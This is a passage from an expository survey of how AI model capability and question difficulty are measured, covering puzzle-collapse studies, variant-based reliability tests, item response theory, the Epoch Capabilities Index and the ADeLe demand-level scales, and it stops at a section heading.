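*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that the experiment had measured answer length rather than reasoning. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. Most models failed before nine disks, so the limit cannot have caused the collapse. Lawsen's explanation is that models stop early to keep their answers short, and one model's output gave this reason for stopping. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models succeeded in nearly all of a small number of trials. This shows that they could write the algorithm, which is a different skill from carrying out thousands of steps without a mistake.

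Lawsen also found that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution, and that Shojaee and colleagues had scored models as failing them. In the puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for more, but a three-person boat is too small for six or more pairs. The error does not affect every River Crossing result, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

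In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they avoided the problem of long answers by asking for only a few moves at a time, but the model still struggled with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. However, asking for fewer moves at a time does not stop errors from accumulating, because one wrong move still spoils the attempt.

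On solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs in a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty in this puzzle, even though adding pairs makes the solution longer.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. They again found that accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell sharply on larger ones, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and improvement on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

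They argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually, so an abrupt fall points to pattern matching. But their paper's formula, $p^L$, predicts an abrupt fall even for a model that makes only occasional slips. They also define the collapse point as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and even a gentle decline has such a point. *LEAD* (2026) uses a more informative design. It gives the model the best strategy and has it write out the position after every move, which distinguishes wrongly chosen moves from correct moves carried out wrongly.

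Several leading developers have since released stronger models, so the sizes at which these models failed are not current limits. As with parity, a model that can run code can avoid the problem by writing a program. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning, and in most work nobody can check each step exactly. They also suspect that models did worse on River Crossing because larger versions are rare on the web. If so, the results partly measure what the models had seen in training.

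### Changing the question but not its difficulty

A model may also have learned only one particular form of a question. To test this, researchers change the question's surface details and keep the underlying problem the same. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) was an early example, based on the maths word problems in GSM8K. In another test from that period, GPT-4 was asked how many sisters a girl's brother has. Its success rate could fall close to zero when only the numbers of brothers and sisters changed.

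*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to current models and very simple tasks, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 families of questions, each with an original and three close variants. At least three out of four people had to solve the original, typically in about a minute.

Each of 18 models answered every question six times. Suppose five of the six answers are right. The accuracy on a single try is then 83%. If we draw four of the six answers at random, at least one is certain to be right, but all four are right only a third of the time. In general, with $c$ right answers out of six,

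$$\Pr(\text{at least one of four right}) = 1 - \frac{\binom{6-c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}, \qquad \Pr(\text{all four right}) = \frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

The probability of at least one success shows how well a model can perform at its best, and the probability of succeeding every time shows how reliable it is. For their strictest score, Kelly and colleagues take the probability of answering a question correctly on all four tries and multiply it across the four questions in a family, so the model has to be right 16 times out of 16. The five best models scored 96–98% on a single try but averaged 86% on this measure. The table shows four of the 18 models.

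| Model | Single try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Single-try accuracy does not determine the strictest score. If Claude Opus 5.5 failed independently on each attempt, it would get 16 in a row right only 23% of the time. It does much better because its failures are concentrated on certain questions. (Some of them were refusals to answer, which cost it 4.4 points on the strictest score.)

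Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they solve almost every family at least once in 16 attempts. This standard is generous, since a model can meet it while always failing three of a family's four questions. On individual questions, GPT-6.2 Astra's best and dependable scores differ by only 0.4 points, compared with 24.5 points for GPT-6 Luna. Astra is therefore hardly inconsistent on individual questions, and it fails about 2% of them nearly every time.

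The variants were also less equal in difficulty than intended. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. Visual errors caused 73% of all wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort lowered its strictest score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on visual ones.

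These figures do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the exam includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. The figures also do not show that people are more dependable. People working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, which is below the leading models' single-try accuracy on the whole exam, and nobody tested people on repeats or variants. To prevent models from training on the questions, Kelly and colleagues have published only 112 of the 544.

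### How well the definitions of difficulty agree

These experiments define difficulty by a problem's size, the number of steps in its solution, people's judgement or success, or models' errors. If these definitions agreed, a researcher could use whichever was easiest to measure. Researchers usually test agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and, like Kendall's $\tau$, ranges from −1 to 1.

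Kordi and colleagues estimated the difficulty of questions from models' answers and compared these estimates with school grade, expert ratings, question and answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak. For example, a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it forwards was among the hardest tenth for models.

Two other papers directly compare people's results with models' results. *HUME* (2025) covers text-embedding tasks, which involve comparing and sorting texts by meaning, and *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) covers code deliberately made hard to read.

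| Items ranked | Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K problems (Kordi and colleagues) | Reasoning steps and models' errors | 0.49 |
| MATH problems (Kordi and colleagues) | Reasoning steps and models' errors | −0.08 |
| 19 combinations of task and language (*HUME*) | People's and models' scores | 0.52 |
| Obscured code (*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*) | People's and reasoning models' accuracy | 0.30 to 0.47 |
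| 19 kinds of simple task (Kelly and colleagues) | People's and models' accuracy | −0.64 |

The way the questions were chosen may exaggerate the last figure. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, and did well on counting objects, which is hard for models. But the writers needed questions that at least one model would fail, so where models are strong, they had to make the questions trickier, which also made them harder for people. On code, models without special training in reasoning showed almost no correlation with people.

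Even where human and model difficulty rankings broadly agree, they differ sharply on some items. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgements had got wrong. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although over 80% of people found them. The models also agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people.

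Difficulty measured by models' errors depends on which models a researcher uses. It is very stable when averaged over thousands of models, and Kordi and colleagues got almost the same ranking from a random quarter of them. It is much less stable for a single model. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) sorts problems by whether a model never, sometimes or always solves them. When the researchers replaced GPT-5-nano with the larger gpt-oss-120b, 32.3% of 15,470 problems changed category. The problems also seemed harder when the model had fewer tokens to answer with.

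Labels based on models' errors can also go out of date as a model improves. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) tried to predict a problem's difficulty from a model's internal activity. They predicted human ratings much better than ratings based on models' results, with a correlation of about 0.88 for human ratings of mathematics competition problems. As a small model improved through reinforcement learning, its activity reflected the human ratings more clearly and the model-based ones less. They see this as a reason to prefer human labels. However, a model's activity can reflect how hard a problem is for people even when it isn't equally hard for the model, so their result is compatible with the weak correlations that Kordi and colleagues found.

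## Estimating ability and difficulty from many models' results

Item response theory estimates every model's ability and every question's difficulty together from one table of right and wrong answers. This addresses an apparent circularity in measuring difficulty by models' errors, since a question counts as hard because weak models get it wrong, and a model counts as weak because it gets easy questions wrong. Examiners developed the theory to compare students who had taken different exams.

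### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

The simplest version bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Respondent $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, item $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$, and the probability of a right answer is

$$\Pr(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}.$$

The probability of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, about 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and about 27% when ability is one unit below. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by $e$, about 2.7.

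In the Rasch model, the probability of success rises equally steeply with ability on every item. The two-parameter model multiplies the difference $\theta_i - b_j$ by a discrimination $a_j$, which can differ between items. With a discrimination of 2, an AI model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and one whose ability is one unit below succeeds 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a right answer is weaker evidence of higher ability.

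The choice between these formulas can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a test has five questions with a discrimination of 2 and five with a discrimination of 0.5. One model answers only the first five correctly and another only the last five. The Rasch model gives them the same ability because its estimate depends only on the number of correct answers. The two-parameter model's estimate depends on the sum of the discriminations of the questions answered correctly. That sum is 10 for the first model and 2.5 for the second, so the first is rated much higher.

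A score is evidence of ability only under some theory of how ability produces answers. Even an evaluator who reports a simple average is assuming that every question counts equally. Choosing what counts as success, such as one right answer or several in a row, also depends on such a theory.

### Fitting the scale

Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the results. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) uses a search that holds the item parameters fixed while finding the best-fitting ability for each model, then holds the abilities fixed while finding the best-fitting parameters for each item. The search repeats these two steps until the values stop changing, though the result may not be the best fit overall.

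The resulting scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. In the two-parameter model the scale also has no natural unit, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts therefore have to fix two points on the scale by convention. An ability of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with other values on the same scale.

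### Models that took different tests

We can't use average scores to compare two models that answered different questions, but we can compare them on an ability scale if other models' results link the tests. Suppose one model takes only an easy test and scores 50%, and another takes only a hard test and scores 73%. A third model takes both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If we treat each test as one item with a discrimination of 1, the third model's ability is two units above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's, so the hard test is three units harder. The first model's ability equals the easy test's difficulty, and the second model's is one unit above the hard test's, so the second model is four units above the first. We would expect it to score about 98% on the easy test.

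In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used this method to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 needed to cover every model on every benchmark.

### Tests with fewer questions

An ability estimate can also need fewer questions than an average score, because questions near a model's level are the most informative. In the Rasch model, a question that the model answers correctly with probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)$ to the total information, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about one over the square root of that total. A question with an even chance of success contributes 0.25, while one whose difficulty is three units below the model's ability contributes only 0.045. Reaching a standard error of 0.2 therefore takes 100 of the well-matched questions or about 550 of the easy ones.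 In adaptive testing, the examiner chooses each new question to suit the current estimate of ability.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, estimated ability from the length of each chain of thought as well as from right and wrong answers. They tested more than 80 open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on four sets of competition mathematics problems, one of 500 questions and three of 30 or 40. More able models tended to write longer chains of thought, so length gave extra information about ability. Their method needed fewer questions than ordinary item response theory to estimate ability accurately. This advantage depends on the link between length and ability, which could weaken if developers train models to reason more briefly.

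Both approaches first require an estimate of each question's difficulty, which means running a large set of models on the full set of questions.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes an index based on the work of Ho and colleagues. Their formula is the two-parameter model with a whole benchmark in place of each item. A model with capability $C_m$ has an expected score on benchmark $b$ of

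$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which corresponds to discrimination. They used benchmark averages because results for individual questions are often unavailable. One drawback is that the weight of a set of questions depends on how someone has packaged it. If a publisher split one benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count for about twice as much.

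The original scale set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, at zero. GPT-4's estimated ability was 1.60, GPT-4o's was 1.77 and GPT-5's was 2.65. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models, though it had been fitted to those same scores.

The public index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It combines 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. By 23 October 2026, Fable 5.1's score was 166, level with Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, *The Epoch Brief* announced a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

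A model's ability score can change after the model is released, because Epoch AI refits the whole scale when new results arrive. A difference of a point or two between scores from different dates may therefore come only from the refitting.

### What a gap in index points means

The same gap in points corresponds to different gaps in score on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The last two rows of the table follow from the same formula.

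| Index value | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 166 | 84% | 98.7% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

The eight-point gap on the index between Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 corresponds to about seven percentage points on WeirdML and one on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI finds that the highest index value has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the gap also corresponds to about seven months of progress at that rate. When the index was launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured in human working time.

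Epoch AI says a gain of ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This relies on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. If we stretched the upper part of the scale and changed the curves to match, the predictions would be the same but the gaps between the best models would be larger. The results therefore support the order of the models better than the distances between them.

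Claims that progress is speeding up depend on those distances. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before spring 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. But the same kind of analysis falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate further.

### Uncertainty in the index

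The error bars in the original paper showed how far a value could move before the fit became 5% worse, not how probable different values were. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. This version computes a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope together, and reports the middle 90% for each capability. The interval was 145.3 to 148.5 for o3 and 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because these overlap, the published averages of 147.1 and 144.6 do not settle which model was better.

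Saturated benchmarks make the intervals wider. In a toy model of the index, *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an index value of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4, because at that level a large difference in capability has little effect on the score.

Perfect scores cause a further problem because the new version describes the scatter of scores with a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch AI therefore replaces 100% with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the choice of replacement affects the index. This would be expected, since the logarithm of the beta density depends on the logarithm of the distance from 100%. As a result, 99.9% and 99.99% can have quite different effects on the fit, although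 no user would notice the difference.

Other measures broadly agree with the index. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions between the index and a measure built from different benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines how far the models tested in academic papers trail the best available. The results it rechecks keep the same direction when the index is replaced with Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of answers. Agreement across such a wide range of models is easier to achieve than agreement about the best few.

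Unlike a held-out bound, the 90% intervals are correct only if the index's formula describes the benchmarks well. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make their models' scores on the index too high, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. The index estimates how models compare on tasks like those in its benchmarks, but does not limit how often a model will fail.

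### Few models to calibrate on

A benchmark may have results from only a few dozen models, whereas an exam board can calibrate a question on thousands of students. Ho and colleagues had an average of 35 models per benchmark. Even if we knew every model's ability exactly, a Rasch difficulty estimated from 50 models would have a standard error of at least 0.28 units, so its 95% interval would extend more than half a unit in each direction. For a model whose ability equals the estimated difficulty, the true chance of success could then be anywhere from about 37% to 63%. With 4,000 models, the standard error could fall to about 0.03.

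Running the same model repeatedly reduces the noise in its results, but Takayama and Shimizu point out that it does not add new respondents. They also cite recent simulations showing that reliable estimates are harder to get when there are few models or when abilities do not follow a bell curve. Related models add less information than the same number of unrelated ones, because two models fine-tuned from the same base may make the same mistakes. The usual standard errors treat them as independent.

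Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated how hard these are, because few models had scored well on them. Almost all the results lay on the flat lower part of the curve relating ability to score, where very hard and extremely hard benchmarks produce similar scores.

Takayama and Shimizu propose getting more information from each model by using the probability it assigns to the correct option on a multiple-choice question, which many models can report. Models that give the correct option 55% and 99% would both count as right, but the probabilities distinguish them. They fit these probabilities and ordinary right-or-wrong results in a single two-parameter model, so that AI models with either kind of result share one scale. In their simulations, adding models with probabilities improved the estimates of item parameters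 more efficiently than adding models with only right-or-wrong results. Adding right-or-wrong results, which are noisier, to an already precise sample could even make the estimates worse.

This works only if both kinds of result measure the same thing. The simulations assumed that they did, but real data gives reason to doubt it. The researchers combined results on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, from two public leaderboards and found systematic shifts in ability between the two ways of running the test. Models that reason before answering pose a particular difficulty, since their answer doesn't come straight after the question and so has no simple probability.

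### One ability or several

A single ability number implies that a stronger model has the advantage on every task, but Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Lee's figures include a current example, with GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but behind it, 164 to 167, on software benchmarks. Epoch AI partly addresses the problem by publishing separate values for mathematics, software and cybersecurity.

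Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, argue that even planning involves two abilities. One, operational reasoning, covers questions such as which actions are possible now and what state an action leads to. The other, structural enumeration, covers whether a state can be reached and which facts must become true on every route to the goal. They gave 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds to 11 open models with up to 27 billion weights. The models answered immediately, after a chain of thought, or with files for notes.

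Their preferred model multiplies two Rasch probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{i1}-b_{j1})}} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{i2}-b_{j2})}}.$$

A respondent one unit above the difficulty on one ability and one unit below it on the other has a 20% chance of success (0.73 times 0.27), so strength in one cannot fully make up for weakness in the other. This model predicted held-out answers with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for a model with a single ability.

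The researchers also tried a version that adds the two abilities with equal weight on every question. The sum is one number per respondent, so this version is the single-ability model in another form and could not have predicted much better. The researchers took its failure to improve the predictions as evidence that the abilities are not interchangeable, but this evidence is weaker than it looks.

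They also cite the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter by the logarithm of the sample size. Their published values correspond to a sample size of nine, but there are 11 models, and with a sample size of 11 the criterion would favour a single ability. A related criterion with a smaller penalty favours two abilities, as do the held-out predictions.

Larger models and chains of thought improved operational reasoning but left structural enumeration almost unchanged. This evidence is more persuasive, because we would not expect that difference if both depended on a single ability. The difference may still partly reflect how hard the questions were for these models. Qwen3.5-27B got almost none of the hardest structural questions right, and a test on which models score near zero cannot show small improvements.

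Adding people to the scale strengthens the case for several abilities. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and close to chance on hard science questions, while many models do the reverse, and a single ability cannot produce both patterns. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore fits four abilities, labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question-answering. Each ability has a separate weight for each benchmark, so in this model a sum of abilities can represent different profiles. Four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than one. A version that multiplied probabilities, as in the planning study, failed to converge.

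The results covered only 6% of the possible combinations of respondent and benchmark, and many sets of four abilities fitted them about equally well. Repeated runs converged on one set only after the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups so differently that some forecasts of when AI will overtake them changed by years. A single ability score misses real differences between models, but the available results do not determine which set of scores should replace it.

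### Whether evaluation needs a hidden ability

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would give up hidden abilities altogether. They see no need to suppose that a property called intelligence lies behind a model's results, since tasks that make overlapping demands would produce correlated scores anyway. They propose to measure generality, which they define as a model's expected performance over a distribution $Q$ of tasks:

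$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\left[f_M(t)\right],$$

where $f_M(t)$ is model $M$'s performance on task $t$.

To support this proposal, they offer a theorem about testing on several tasks, and conclude that with $n$ tasks and $m$ items per task, the error in estimating average performance shrinks as $1/\sqrt{nm}$. Their derivation instead gives the sum of a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$ and a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so adding items to each task does not reduce the second term.

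The formula for generalised accuracy, with tasks in place of questions and items in place of attempts, shows why the $1/\sqrt{nm}$ rate is wrong. For one fixed model, the squared standard error is $B/n + W/(nm)$, where $B$ is the variance between tasks and $W$ is the variance within them. If the model's accuracy varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the tester uses ten tasks with 1,000 items each, the standard error is about 6.3 points. The $1/\sqrt{nm}$ rate would give about half a point. Testing on $n$ tasks instead of one does divide the error by $\sqrt n$, as the theorem's wording says.

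Dhar and colleagues also argue that an average is not enough, because one model may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. This is a good point, but it counts against their definition of generality, which is an average. They therefore add a measure based on how success falls with difficulty, equal to one over the spread of the model's successes along the difficulty scale. Used alone, this measure favours weaker models. By their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond scores about 3.5, and a model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 scores about 1.2. The measure also requires a definition of difficulty, which is one of the two things that item response theory estimates.

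Even if their objection to treating intelligence as a real property is right, ability estimates can still be useful. An analyst can use an ability as a compact way to predict scores, just as an economist can use a price index without believing that a general price exists. If every model had taken the same representative set of tasks, its average score would often be enough. But in Ho and colleagues' data, about four-fifths of the scores were missing, and an average of the rest would be too high for models that had taken only easy benchmarks.

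## Scales rated by task demands

Item response theory cannot estimate the difficulty of a question until many models have answered it. Evaluators can instead rate difficulty from the question itself, before any model attempts it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced a detailed example of this approach, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), in the preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Nature* published the final version in April 2026.

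### The rubrics

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural science. The remaining two describe things that make a question harder without calling for more ability or knowledge. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, where a model might have memorised the answer. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to finish the task. Ten easy sums marked as a single question have a higher volume than one sum but demand no more skill at arithmetic. A separate number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

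A demand level is a rating of how much of one ability a task requires. It runs from 0, when the task does not need the ability, to 5+, which covers level 5 and everything above it. The rubric for each scale describes every level and gives three example questions per level.

Zhou and colleagues tied the levels to the share of people who could solve a question, to make levels comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can solve a question at level $l$, which is one in ten at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 4. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

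### How a language model rates the questions

Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, covering 63 kinds of task. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each question on 18 scales, using one rubric at a time and writing out its reasoning before giving a level. This produced 289,944 ratings.

To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions on each scale, with three people rating each question. The measure of agreement was

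$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the ratings given to a question and $\sigma^2$ is the variance expected if raters picked levels at random (about 2.9 for six levels). The human raters' agreement with each other ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the scales, with an average of 0.83. They then settled their differences by discussion or majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with the result averaged 0.86, which corresponds to a typical difference of roughly one level.

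Other annotators gave similar results. DeepSeek-V3 had an average agreement of 0.83 with the human consensus, and a much smaller Llama model had 0.74.

### From ratings to an ability level

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on all the questions. OpenAI's o1 had the highest overall accuracy. To find a model's ability on one scale, they plotted its success rate at each demand level and fitted an S-shaped curve, as in item response theory. Its ability is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time.

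Most questions make several demands at once, so a model may fail a question for reasons unrelated to the scale being measured. For each level of a scale, Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only questions whose other demands were no higher than that level. For knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of these correctly, and its ability on this scale was 4.3.

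An ability level depends less on the mix of questions than an average score does. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would lower Llama's accuracy to below 40%, but it would not change Llama's success rate at each level or its ability level. Testing more models would not change the ability level either, whereas it can shift every value on a scale fitted by item response theory.

### One question from rubric to prediction

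In one logic puzzle, every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D and every D is an E, and the task is to work out how A relates to E. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other people's minds. A 14-billion-weight model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1 has a logical reasoning ability of 4.3. In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues use the Rasch model's formula to convert the difference between ability and demand into a probability. Here the difference is 0.3, which gives a 57% chance that the model's logical reasoning is good enough for the puzzle.

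Success also depends on a task's other demands. A typical GSM8K word problem has demand levels of 2 for quantitative reasoning, 1 for logical reasoning and 0 for abstraction. The same model's abilities on these scales are 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2, so its probabilities of success on the three scales are 92%, 96% and 99%. On the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, the demands are about 4 on all three scales, and the probabilities fall to 62%, 57% and 55%.

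If a model needs all three abilities and they fail independently, we can multiply the probabilities. The predicted accuracy is then 88% on GSM8K and 20% on the hard OlymMATH problems, compared with measured accuracies of 90.5% and 13.3%. Two benchmarks are far too few to establish the multiplication rule, but they show how moderately higher demands can cause a large drop in accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues instead used a kind of average of the probabilities, which distinguished successes from failures fairly well but often misestimated the probability of success. Their main predictor is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and they trained a separate one for each model. Each forest receives a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability, but not its text, and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly.

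### How accurate the predictions are

The main measure of accuracy is the AUROC. It is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question that it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

Zhou and colleagues tested the forests on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it. The table compares results from the full set of ratings with results from smaller sets. Each result is an average over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

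| Information given to the predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demand levels and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful of these | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The two main baselines used the question's text. A Llama model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned to predict success, matched the full ratings on familiar tasks, scoring 0.84, but scored only 0.79 on new tasks. A forest that used average word vectors (numbers representing the meanings of words) scored 0.805 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new ones. Both baselines did much worse on new benchmarks. The forests' probabilities were well calibrated, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

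The ratings therefore carry over to new material better than patterns in the text do. Part of any predictor's success on familiar tasks may come from identifying which benchmark a question belongs to, since GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on date arithmetic. This does not help on a benchmark that was absent from the predictor's training data.

However, the advantage of the 18 scales over asking GPT-4o how hard a question is shrinks from 0.11 on familiar tasks to 0.05 on new benchmarks. The scales are more informative about why a model fails, but a single difficulty rating provides most of the predictive power on new benchmarks, where prediction is most useful.

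According to Microsoft's article *ADeLe*, the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, but AUROC is not the percentage of correct predictions. On new tasks, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.85.

The drop on new benchmarks came mainly from the reasoning models. When DeepSeek-V3 supplied the ratings, the AUROC fell from 0.84 on familiar tasks to 0.67 on new benchmarks for o1, and from 0.88 to 0.80 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions on new benchmarks partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. Today's leading models are much stronger than o1, so challenging them would take even harder questions.

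### Human difficulty and machine difficulty

The rubrics describe what people find demanding, but human and model rankings of question difficulty often agree poorly. If the rubrics missed what makes questions hard for models, models would not fail more often as demand rose. Zhou and colleagues tested this on questions where one demand was at least as high as all the others. Success fell as demand rose on 17 of the 18 scales, and the correlation was stronger than 0.25 on 14 of them. The exception was spatial and physical reasoning, for which the benchmarks contained few demanding questions.

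This is better agreement than Kordi and colleagues found between human ratings and model difficulty, probably because they compared questions within one dataset at a time. ADeLe ranges from simple date calculations to olympiad problems, and people and models are more likely to agree about such large differences in difficulty.

The rubrics can still miss weaknesses in models that people do not share. In the word puzzles described earlier, models almost always missed some common words that most people found. By the rule of thumb, such a puzzle belongs near the bottom of every scale, so its demand levels would suggest that a capable model should solve it.

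### Questions beyond the annotator

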